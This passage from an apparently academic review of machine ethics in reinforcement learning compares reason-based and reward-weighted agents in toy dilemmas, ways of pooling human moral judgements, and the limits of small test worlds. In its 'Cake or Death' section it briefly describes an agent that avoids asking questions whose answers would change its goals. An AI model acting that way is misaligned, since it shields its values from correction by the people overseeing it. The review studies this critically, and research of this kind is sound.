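The reason-based agent detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes, the same as the number of pushes. It had learned the judge's ranking perfectly and pushed people only when the ranking allowed it. But the agent with weighted rewards rescued everyone without pushing anybody. It had learned that a drowning person stayed afloat long enough for the agent to wait one step while the bridge cleared. It had also learned where people fell in, so it often waited there. The reason-based agent often finished its delivery before anybody fell, so it made fewer rescues.

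Dargasz argues that the second agent had fitted its moral priorities too closely to one environment, because a real rescuer would not know how long somebody could stay afloat. Results from another map provide some evidence for this. An agent with weighted rewards rescued people in all 877 episodes in which someone was in the water, but after Dargasz moved the place where people fell in, it made only 61 rescues in 791 such episodes. The reason-based agent also did badly after the move, with 99 rescues in 396 episodes, because its rescue network kept directing it to the old spot. However, Dargasz could repair it by retraining only that network, while the other agent needed its weights recalculated and complete retraining.

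On a larger map with three bridges and four people, the reason-based agent made 568 rescues in 577 episodes with someone in the water. It pushed 40 people, again equal to the number of conflicts. The program that calculates the weights for the other method had not finished after two hours.

These results support the modular design, but they don't show that the pushes were justified. The agent's ranking didn't include how urgent a rescue was or how likely a push was to succeed. Dargasz tested this by starting every episode in the dilemma and making two outcomes random. A collision now sent the person on the bridge into the water half the time, and the person already in the water had a fixed probability of drowning at each step.

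| Probability of drowning at each step | Successful rescues in 1,000 episodes | People pushed off the bridge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 |

The agent rushed across the bridge in all three cases. Dargasz considers this an advantage when the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.11, since such a small change should not reverse an agent's priorities. At 0.30, however, the agent pushed more people off the bridge than it rescued from the dilemma, and Dargasz accepts that consequences should perhaps matter. A fixed ranking can account for them only if somebody adds a conditional rule, such as rescuing first only if there is a reasonable chance of arriving in time. Choosing a threshold for that rule would again be difficult.

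Strict priority can also be wasteful when no one is in danger. In another test, a person was stuck in the water but not at risk of drowning. By taking a slightly longer route, an agent could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue. Both agents went straight to the person because they always put moral duties above the task. Most people would probably accept the small delay, but neither design could represent that judgement.

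### Writing exceptions into a code

A ranking settles a conflict between two norms, but sometimes a norm should not apply at all. Neufeld gives the example of jurisdictions that forbid drivers to proceed at a red light but allow a right turn if it is safe. Turning right is a way of proceeding, so a ban without exceptions would forbid it. The supervisor's logic lets a permission override the ban under stated conditions, while the ban still applies otherwise.

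Neufeld tested this with a simulated merchant that collected wood and ore on its way through a forest. One code required the merchant to protect the environment by not cutting down trees or taking wood, but made an exception if it had no wood yet. The merchant harvested the first tree it came to and left all the others. A list of forbidden actions could reproduce this behaviour only if the state recorded whether the merchant already had wood.

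A code can also include norms for what an agent should do after breaking another norm. Another merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attacked it in one, it had to surrender its goods instead of fighting. At first, the only road led through a dangerous area, so the merchant could not avoid breaking the first norm. It gave up its goods when attacked, and later took a safe road when it had the choice. Logicians call the second norm a contrary-to-duty obligation. A list of bans cannot express such an obligation, because it forbids or allows each action regardless of earlier violations. The robot that has just pulled onto a lawn to let an ambulance pass might have an obligation of this kind to return to the street by the shortest route.

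Exceptions cause particular problems for codes learned from people's reactions. Suppose that after one complaint, the robot assigns a probability of 0.80 to the garden being forbidden. It then crosses the garden with insulin for a patient who urgently needs it, and the owner watches without objecting. If the robot treats this silence like any other, the probability falls to 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, it would go back to crossing the garden with ordinary parcels, even though the owner meant to tolerate only the emergency.

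Demonstrations can produce the same mistake. If one courier carrying insulin cut across the garden, Scobee and Sastry's method could no longer infer a ban on crossing it. The learner could avoid this by considering a narrower ban, such as one on crossing the garden without urgent medicine, but only if the state records what is in the parcel. In the reason-based design, the patient's relatives could say that the robot should have taken the fastest route because the patient needed insulin. The robot would then rank that duty above staying off the lawn and keep the original norm for other deliveries.

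It is harder to say how many exceptions a code should contain, as rules against jumping a queue show. If a pharmacist hands a customer the wrong medicine, the other people waiting would probably let that customer go straight back to the counter. They would be less patient with someone who was in a hurry, even if each took only a minute to serve. A code based only on the length of the delay would treat the two cases alike.

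One test, which philosophers call universalisation, is to ask what would happen if everybody in the same position did the same. Suppose a lawn can recover from three crossings a day and 30 robots work in the neighbourhood. No single crossing does any damage, so a code about effects might allow each robot to cross, but if all 30 did, they would wear a path into the grass. A fixed ban prevents this without any robot having to predict what the others will do. But if only one delivery a month involves urgent insulin, the lawn would survive even if every robot were allowed to cross for that reason. The test therefore supports an exception for urgent medicine and counts against one for robots that are running late. To apply it, the designer needs to know how often each reason would arise across the neighbourhood, which cannot be learned from one robot's delivery record.

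## What the human judgements and the small tests can support

The garden owner's objection to the robot could be evidence of the owner's own view, of a norm the neighbourhood shares, or of what is actually wrong. Each interpretation needs different data.

### What an objection is evidence of

One honest answer from the owner is nearly enough to establish the owner's own view. That view is the relevant one for a private lawn, because the owner is entitled to decide who crosses it. To learn a neighbourhood norm, the robot would also have to hear from other residents, including those who seldom complain, because the owner's answer is a sample of one.

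Treating objections as evidence of what is right is more ambitious, because it assumes that the judges are reliable. If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time, so consulting more people makes the verdict less accurate. Nobody can measure these percentages without already knowing the right answers. Tennant and colleagues point out that ordinary task learning has measurable objectives and ground-truth examples, and that moral alignment is a different kind of problem. A study that trains an agent on people's ratings and scores it with the same ratings therefore measures agreement with those people.

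### When the judges disagree

Suppose three people judge the robot's routes. The owner objects only to the garden route. A neighbour objects only to the street route, because the robot is noisy. A customer waiting for a parcel has no objections. The designer still has to choose a rule for turning these answers into bans.

| Rule for banning a route | The code forbids | Route taken | Task return |
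| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than half of the judges object | Nothing | Garden | 16 |
| More than half of the votes, with three votes for the owner and one for each of the others | Garden | Street | 10 |
| Any judge objects | Garden and street | Bypass | 4 |

The judges' answers are the same in every row, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from the rule for combining them. Under majority voting, two people with no claim to the garden can let the robot in. The weighted vote protects the owner, but someone has to choose the weights, and they should probably change with the question. For example, the neighbour has a better claim to extra votes when the question is about noise in the street.

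Mistaken judgements also affect the rules differently. Suppose, as before, that each person objects with probability 0.8 to an action that is really forbidden and 0.05 to one that is not. With three independent judges, banning whatever anyone objects to catches 99% of the forbidden actions but also bans 14% of the acceptable ones. Banning only what a majority objects to catches 90% of the forbidden actions and bans 0.7% of the acceptable ones. With 20 judges, the single-objector rule would ban 64% of acceptable actions, so it becomes less usable as more people give feedback.

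This favours majorities only if all the judges are trying to report the same fact. If the question is whether the owner consents, the owner's objection isn't an error just because two neighbours stay silent. A single objector should have a veto over matters that are theirs to decide, while a majority seems better for norms that everyone shares.

Collecting reasons as well as verdicts can change the result. Suppose three people accept that the robot must stay off any lawn that is both private and wet. The owner thinks this lawn is both, the neighbour thinks it is private but dry, and the customer thinks it is wet but public. Only the owner would forbid the crossing, so a majority vote on the verdict would allow it. But two people say the lawn is private and two say it is wet, so a program that took a majority vote on each fact and then applied the rule would forbid the crossing. Philosophers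 call this the discursive dilemma. It would affect any agent that learns from the reasons people name.

People could instead rate how strongly they object, and the program could add up the ratings. But if one person's scale goes down to −10 and another's goes down to −100, the second person may have ten times the influence when both are equally annoyed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* raises the same problem for ethical theories, whose rewards often have no obvious common scale.

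In 2016, *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* listed how to choose teachers and handle conflicts between them as an open problem. It suggested that one person could teach the agent and take responsibility for its actions, or that the agent could learn everyone's preferences and maximise some combination of them. The second option needs a rule for combining preferences, which the first avoids by making one person's view the norm.

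### How people think a compromise should be struck

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people whether adding up the benefits to each group or multiplying them (the Nash product) gives the best compromise. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals, each of which helped three equally large groups by different amounts. In one example, the benefits were dollars saved per medical visit.

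| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal, which leaves one group with almost nothing, while the product favours the third. When the two rules disagreed, 54% of answers matched the product and 17% matched the sum. When charts illustrated the proposals, 67% to 76% matched the product, even with a chart designed to make the sum easy to see.

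Moore and colleagues explain that the sum and the product belong to one family of rules, which differ in how heavily they penalise inequality. The rule that penalises it most considers only the worst-off group, and participants preferred the product to that rule as well. A product falls sharply when anyone gets almost nothing. Applied to a moral code, it would therefore give the lone objector more influence than a sum does, but less than an absolute veto.

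That goes well beyond the data, though. Every proposal made every group at least slightly better off, and the researchers excluded values below 1 because the product gives meaningless results for them. The study therefore did not test when a group may harm one person for everyone else's benefit, which is the usual question about a ban. All the participants were adults in the United States. Without charts, only 42% chose the proposal that both rules recommended. Guessing would have given 33%, so some participants probably found the numbers hard to follow.

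### Fifty actions rated by people

Few researchers have used people's moral ratings directly as an agent's reward. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) did so with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or asking a police officer for directions. Twenty people rated how ethical each action was, from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and the researchers averaged their ratings. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs.

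The researchers wanted to know whether an agent learns moral ratings faster, and does less harm while learning, if it groups actions as people do. Their agents predicted an action's rating from the ratings of similar actions. A penalty for stealing sweets would also discourage an agent from stealing a coin if it treated the two as similar. Each agent received a fixed table of similarities from one of 20 language models. The researchers measured how human-like each table was by its rank correlation with people's answers, where 1 means the same order. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so none of the models was very close to people.

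The experiment had two phases.

1. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent saw ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and chose one. It received a reward close to that action's average human rating and updated its predictions.
2. The agent then chose among the other 25 actions without any further learning.

An action counted as harmful if its average rating was below 50. The table shows each result's correlation with how closely the agent's similarities matched those of humans.

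| | Average rating of the chosen actions | Number of harmful choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| While learning | +0.36 | +0.14 |
| With new actions | +0.63 | −0.69 |

On new actions, agents with more human-like similarities chose better and caused less harm. While learning, they also chose better actions on average, but they made slightly more harmful choices. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra harmful choices had ratings just below 50, while choices with ratings near 0 became rarer. They conclude that learning was still safer. The higher average rating fits that explanation, but they do not report the number of harmful choices at each level of severity. The same pattern appeared for compassion, integrity and loyalty, three of the nine other values they tested. The evidence that human-like similarities help with new actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make learning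 safer.

A control experiment compared an agent that used the human similarity ratings with one that used similarities based only on the length of each description. The first agent made 38 harmful choices in 1,000 while learning and 18 with new actions, compared with 594 and 438 for the second. The quality of the similarities clearly matters a great deal, but no language model produced ratings as good as the human ones, so the low figures show what would be possible with a perfect copy of the human ratings.

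The researchers also had nine chat models, from 2024 or earlier, play the game by reading the past actions and their rewards. Most averaged less than one harmful choice, presumably because their training had already covered moral questions of this kind. The task was too easy to show much about how the models differ.

Using the average rating as the reward also hides disagreement. If 11 people rate an action at 20 and nine rate it at 90, the average is 51.5. The action then counts as harmless, although most raters consider it bad and a single-objector rule would ban it.

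### What a single choice leaves untested

In this task, a choice has no effect on later options. Several of the descriptions contain a short history, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride to work. The raters judged the whole story, but the agent only had to pick the sentence. In a Markov decision process, the agent would first have to decide whether to get into the taxi, and getting in without money would be the mistake. The experiment therefore cannot show whether human-like similarities would help an agent avoid the locking gate or work out which step of a run people objected to.

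Small error rates also matter more in a sequence. Eighteen harmful choices in 1,000 is a rate of 1.8%. If each run contained ten choices at that error rate and the errors were independent, about 17% of runs would include at least one harmful choice.

The moral rating was also the agent's only reward. The agent had no parcel to deliver, so it never had to choose between a good rating and a higher task return. The delivery robot loses 6 points by staying off the lawn, and the ratings experiment does not show whether an agent that had learned to avoid trespassing would still do so at that loss.

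### A separate standard for morality

An advantage of the ratings experiment is that its reward represented only morality. Knoks and Slavkovik argue that without a standard of moral rightness, there is no principled basis for calling an agent's behaviour moral. In reinforcement learning, the natural standard would be a reward function for morality alone. An action or policy would be morally right if it was best by that function, regardless of how well it served the task.

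Knoks and Slavkovik apply this to the Pac-Man agent that learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts. It learned negative rewards for eating ghosts but positive rewards for eating dots and clearing the board, because the demonstrators had also been trying to win. They conclude that these rewards describe neither morality nor the game, and that the agent's behaviour therefore has no clear moral status.

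The delivery robot would have the same problem if it learned a reward from watching couriers. The couriers hurry and stay off the lawn, so the learned reward would be higher for fast deliveries as well as for staying off the lawn. A robot that delivered the parcel by crossing the lawn could then score higher than one that stayed off the lawn and failed to deliver, but the higher score wouldn't mean it had behaved better. This seems a sound objection to calling the learned reward a measure of ethics, though it doesn't make the method useless for keeping Pac-Man away from ghosts.

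Their other main objection is that one number cannot represent several reasons. Smoking a cigarette is good for the smoker in one respect, because it is pleasant, and bad in another, because it damages health, but a single reward allows for only one respect. If the robot gains 5 moral points for bringing insulin and loses 5 for crossing a lawn, the trip scores 0, the same as an uneventful trip along the street. The score doesn't show that the robot owes somebody an apology for crossing the lawn. The only justification the robot could give for its choice is that it maximised its reward.

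Engineers can avoid this by using several reward functions. Knoks and Slavkovik think that later work by Rodríguez Soto and colleagues partly solves the problem, because it gives each value its own reward. But that work ranks the values in a fixed order, while the relative importance of a promise and someone's welfare may depend on the situation. It also treats achievement in the task as an ethical value and sometimes ranks it above others, so the agent may learn to put its task ahead of a moral concern.

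### Cake or Death

The forum post *Cake, or death!* describes an agent that doesn't know whether baking a cake or killing people is ethical, and weighs each possible set of values by the probability that it is correct. Abel and colleagues explain that this approach is flawed because the agent may avoid information that it foresees would change its goals. They therefore treat the correct values as a hidden fact about the world, which asking a question can reveal but not change. With this separate standard, the agent can no longer make its goal easier by not asking.

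With even odds, baking at once has an expected value of 0.5, killing at once 1.5, and asking first 2. An agent that couldn't ask would therefore kill three people. It would prefer killing to baking whenever the probability that killing is ethical exceeded 25%, because the reward function has no penalty for killing people when doing so is unethical. With a penalty of 3 points, killing would have an expected value of 0 at even odds, and the agent would bake the cake.

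Knoks and Slavkovik see this model's "true" ethical reward function as a strength, but they object that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally, because it maximises expected reward. That seems their weakest objection, since an agent that doesn't know what is right can hardly do better than act on its expectations. The more serious problem is that the function itself can rank killing highest, so a separate moral standard doesn't guarantee acceptable verdicts.

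### Compliance with a stated code

Engineers can reply that they are making a more modest claim. Svegliato and colleagues define an ethically compliant system as one that completes its task while following a given ethical framework. An inspector can check whether a system meets this definition without settling any dispute in moral philosophy. The table applies both criteria to three cases.

| Case | Follows its stated code? | Has a separate moral standard? | Would most people object? |
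| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent kills three people after its companion says that killing is ethical | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pac-Man eats no ghosts because of rewards learned from demonstrations | Yes | No | Probably not |
| The robot crosses the garden because speed is worth more than its moral penalty | No | Yes | Yes |

Compliance is the more useful criterion for the robot in the last row because anyone can observe the violation. With a separate standard, we can also explain that the violation happened because the task reward outweighed the moral penalty. The objection in the Pac-Man case is to what the researchers can justifiably claim about the agent, not to its behaviour.

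Both criteria miss the first case, where the fault lies in the standard itself. Someone who had no part in setting the standard has to judge the result to detect that fault. Knoks and Slavkovik don't treat their own criterion as decisive. A claim of compliance is clear enough to be worth making if it names the code and who wrote it, but the conclusion should not then replace "compliant" with "moral".

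### The case for small worlds

*Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, notes that reinforcement learning has attracted particular interest since agents learned to play computer games at a human level. Most of the moral tests also take place in games and grids. *Passing the Moral Turing Test* (Haas, 2020) proposes using reinforcement learning in such worlds to study how people make moral decisions, then using the results to design systems that could pass a moral Turing test, in which a machine's moral answers must be indistinguishable from a person's. In one example, an agent in a grid learns to trade off profit against fair dealing, as people do in economic experiments.

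The Ultimatum Game is a standard experiment of this kind. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Researchers can compare an agent's offers with those of real people, which gives a small test world a standard that its designer did not invent. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) trained agents to play this game against a program that imitates human behaviour, so that the agents could learn about fairness without the cost of using people.

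Matching people's offers does not show that an agent values fairness, however. Suppose two players are splitting 10 pounds, and people accept an offer of 3 half the time and always accept an offer of 5. An agent that cares only about money expects to keep 3.50 on average if it offers 3 and 5 if it offers 5, so it splits the money equally. If people accepted an offer of 3 90% of the time, the same agent would expect 6.30 from making it, and would offer 3 instead.

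Reinecke, Kunesch and colleagues (2023) designed a test around this difference. They reason that morally motivated behaviour should persist as it requires a greater sacrifice, and they measure how much an agent's behaviour changes as the sacrifice grows. Agents whose rewards took account of others changed their behaviour less. The test requires a world simple enough for the researchers to control the size of the sacrifice, which supports Haas's case.

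### What small worlds leave out

In many of the tests, the judge is a program, such as the faultless "parent" or the moral judge on the bridge. This lets researchers count false positives and false negatives exactly, because the correct code is known in advance. But unlike people, these programs don't get tired or disagree with each other, and their rules usually fit the learner's model. These tests show whether a method can recover a rule that somebody has already written down.

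The designers also tend to label the moral features in advance. The agent's state may record that a person is drowning or that land is private, and in *MoralityGym* the software determines who has been harmed. A real robot would have to recognise these things through a camera. If it recognised only 90% of private lawns, a perfectly enforced ban on crossing them would still let it cross one in ten of those on its route. The learned conscience in the Jiminy Cricket games missed many immoral actions, which suggests that recognition may be harder than enforcement.

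Researchers usually test a method in very few worlds, and running more episodes in the same worlds cannot make up for that. If a learned ban works in all five worlds of a test, and those five are a random sample of the settings the agent will meet, the ban could still fail in up to 45% of settings at the 95% confidence level. This holds even if the agent completed thousands of episodes in each world. Lowering that figure to 5% would take 59 successes in 59 worlds. In practice the sample isn't random, because designers build worlds to suit the problem they want to study.

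Small worlds provide good evidence about mechanisms. A single grid can show that a shield can block a forbidden move, or that an agent can reach a dead end where every move is forbidden. A failure is often more informative than a success, because if a method can't learn a simple rule from a perfect judge with labelled features, there is little reason to expect it to work on a street. There are exceptions, because a smaller world can be harder. Neufeld's miniature maze was harder for the supervised Pac-Man than the full-sized one.

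Readers can also check a small test by hand. In the second problem from Abel and colleagues, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, and it does not know whether its owner cares more about the object or the robot. The short route will probably destroy the robot, while the long one has a 5% chance of losing the object. The robot loses half a point if it asks the owner. Abel and colleagues conclude that, if there is a fire, the robot should ask.

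By the paper's figures, always taking the long route is worth 5.7. Asking first is worth 5.2 if the owner prefers the robot and 6.0 if the owner prefers the object, ignoring the discount for delay. If the two preferences are equally likely, asking averages 5.6, so the robot should not ask. But the 5.7 seems to leave out the 10 points lost when the object burns. With that loss included, the long route is worth 5.2 and asking is worth 5.35, so asking is better by 0.15, as the paper concludes. The error would have been much harder to find in a large simulation, but the narrow margin also shows how much the robot's good behaviour depends on numbers its designers chose.

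To find out whether a learned ban holds in new settings, researchers would need to train an agent in some worlds, test it in others designed by different people, and have new judges decide which of its actions were wrong. The ratings experiment did test agents on 25 new actions, but these came from the same dataset and the same people had rated them.
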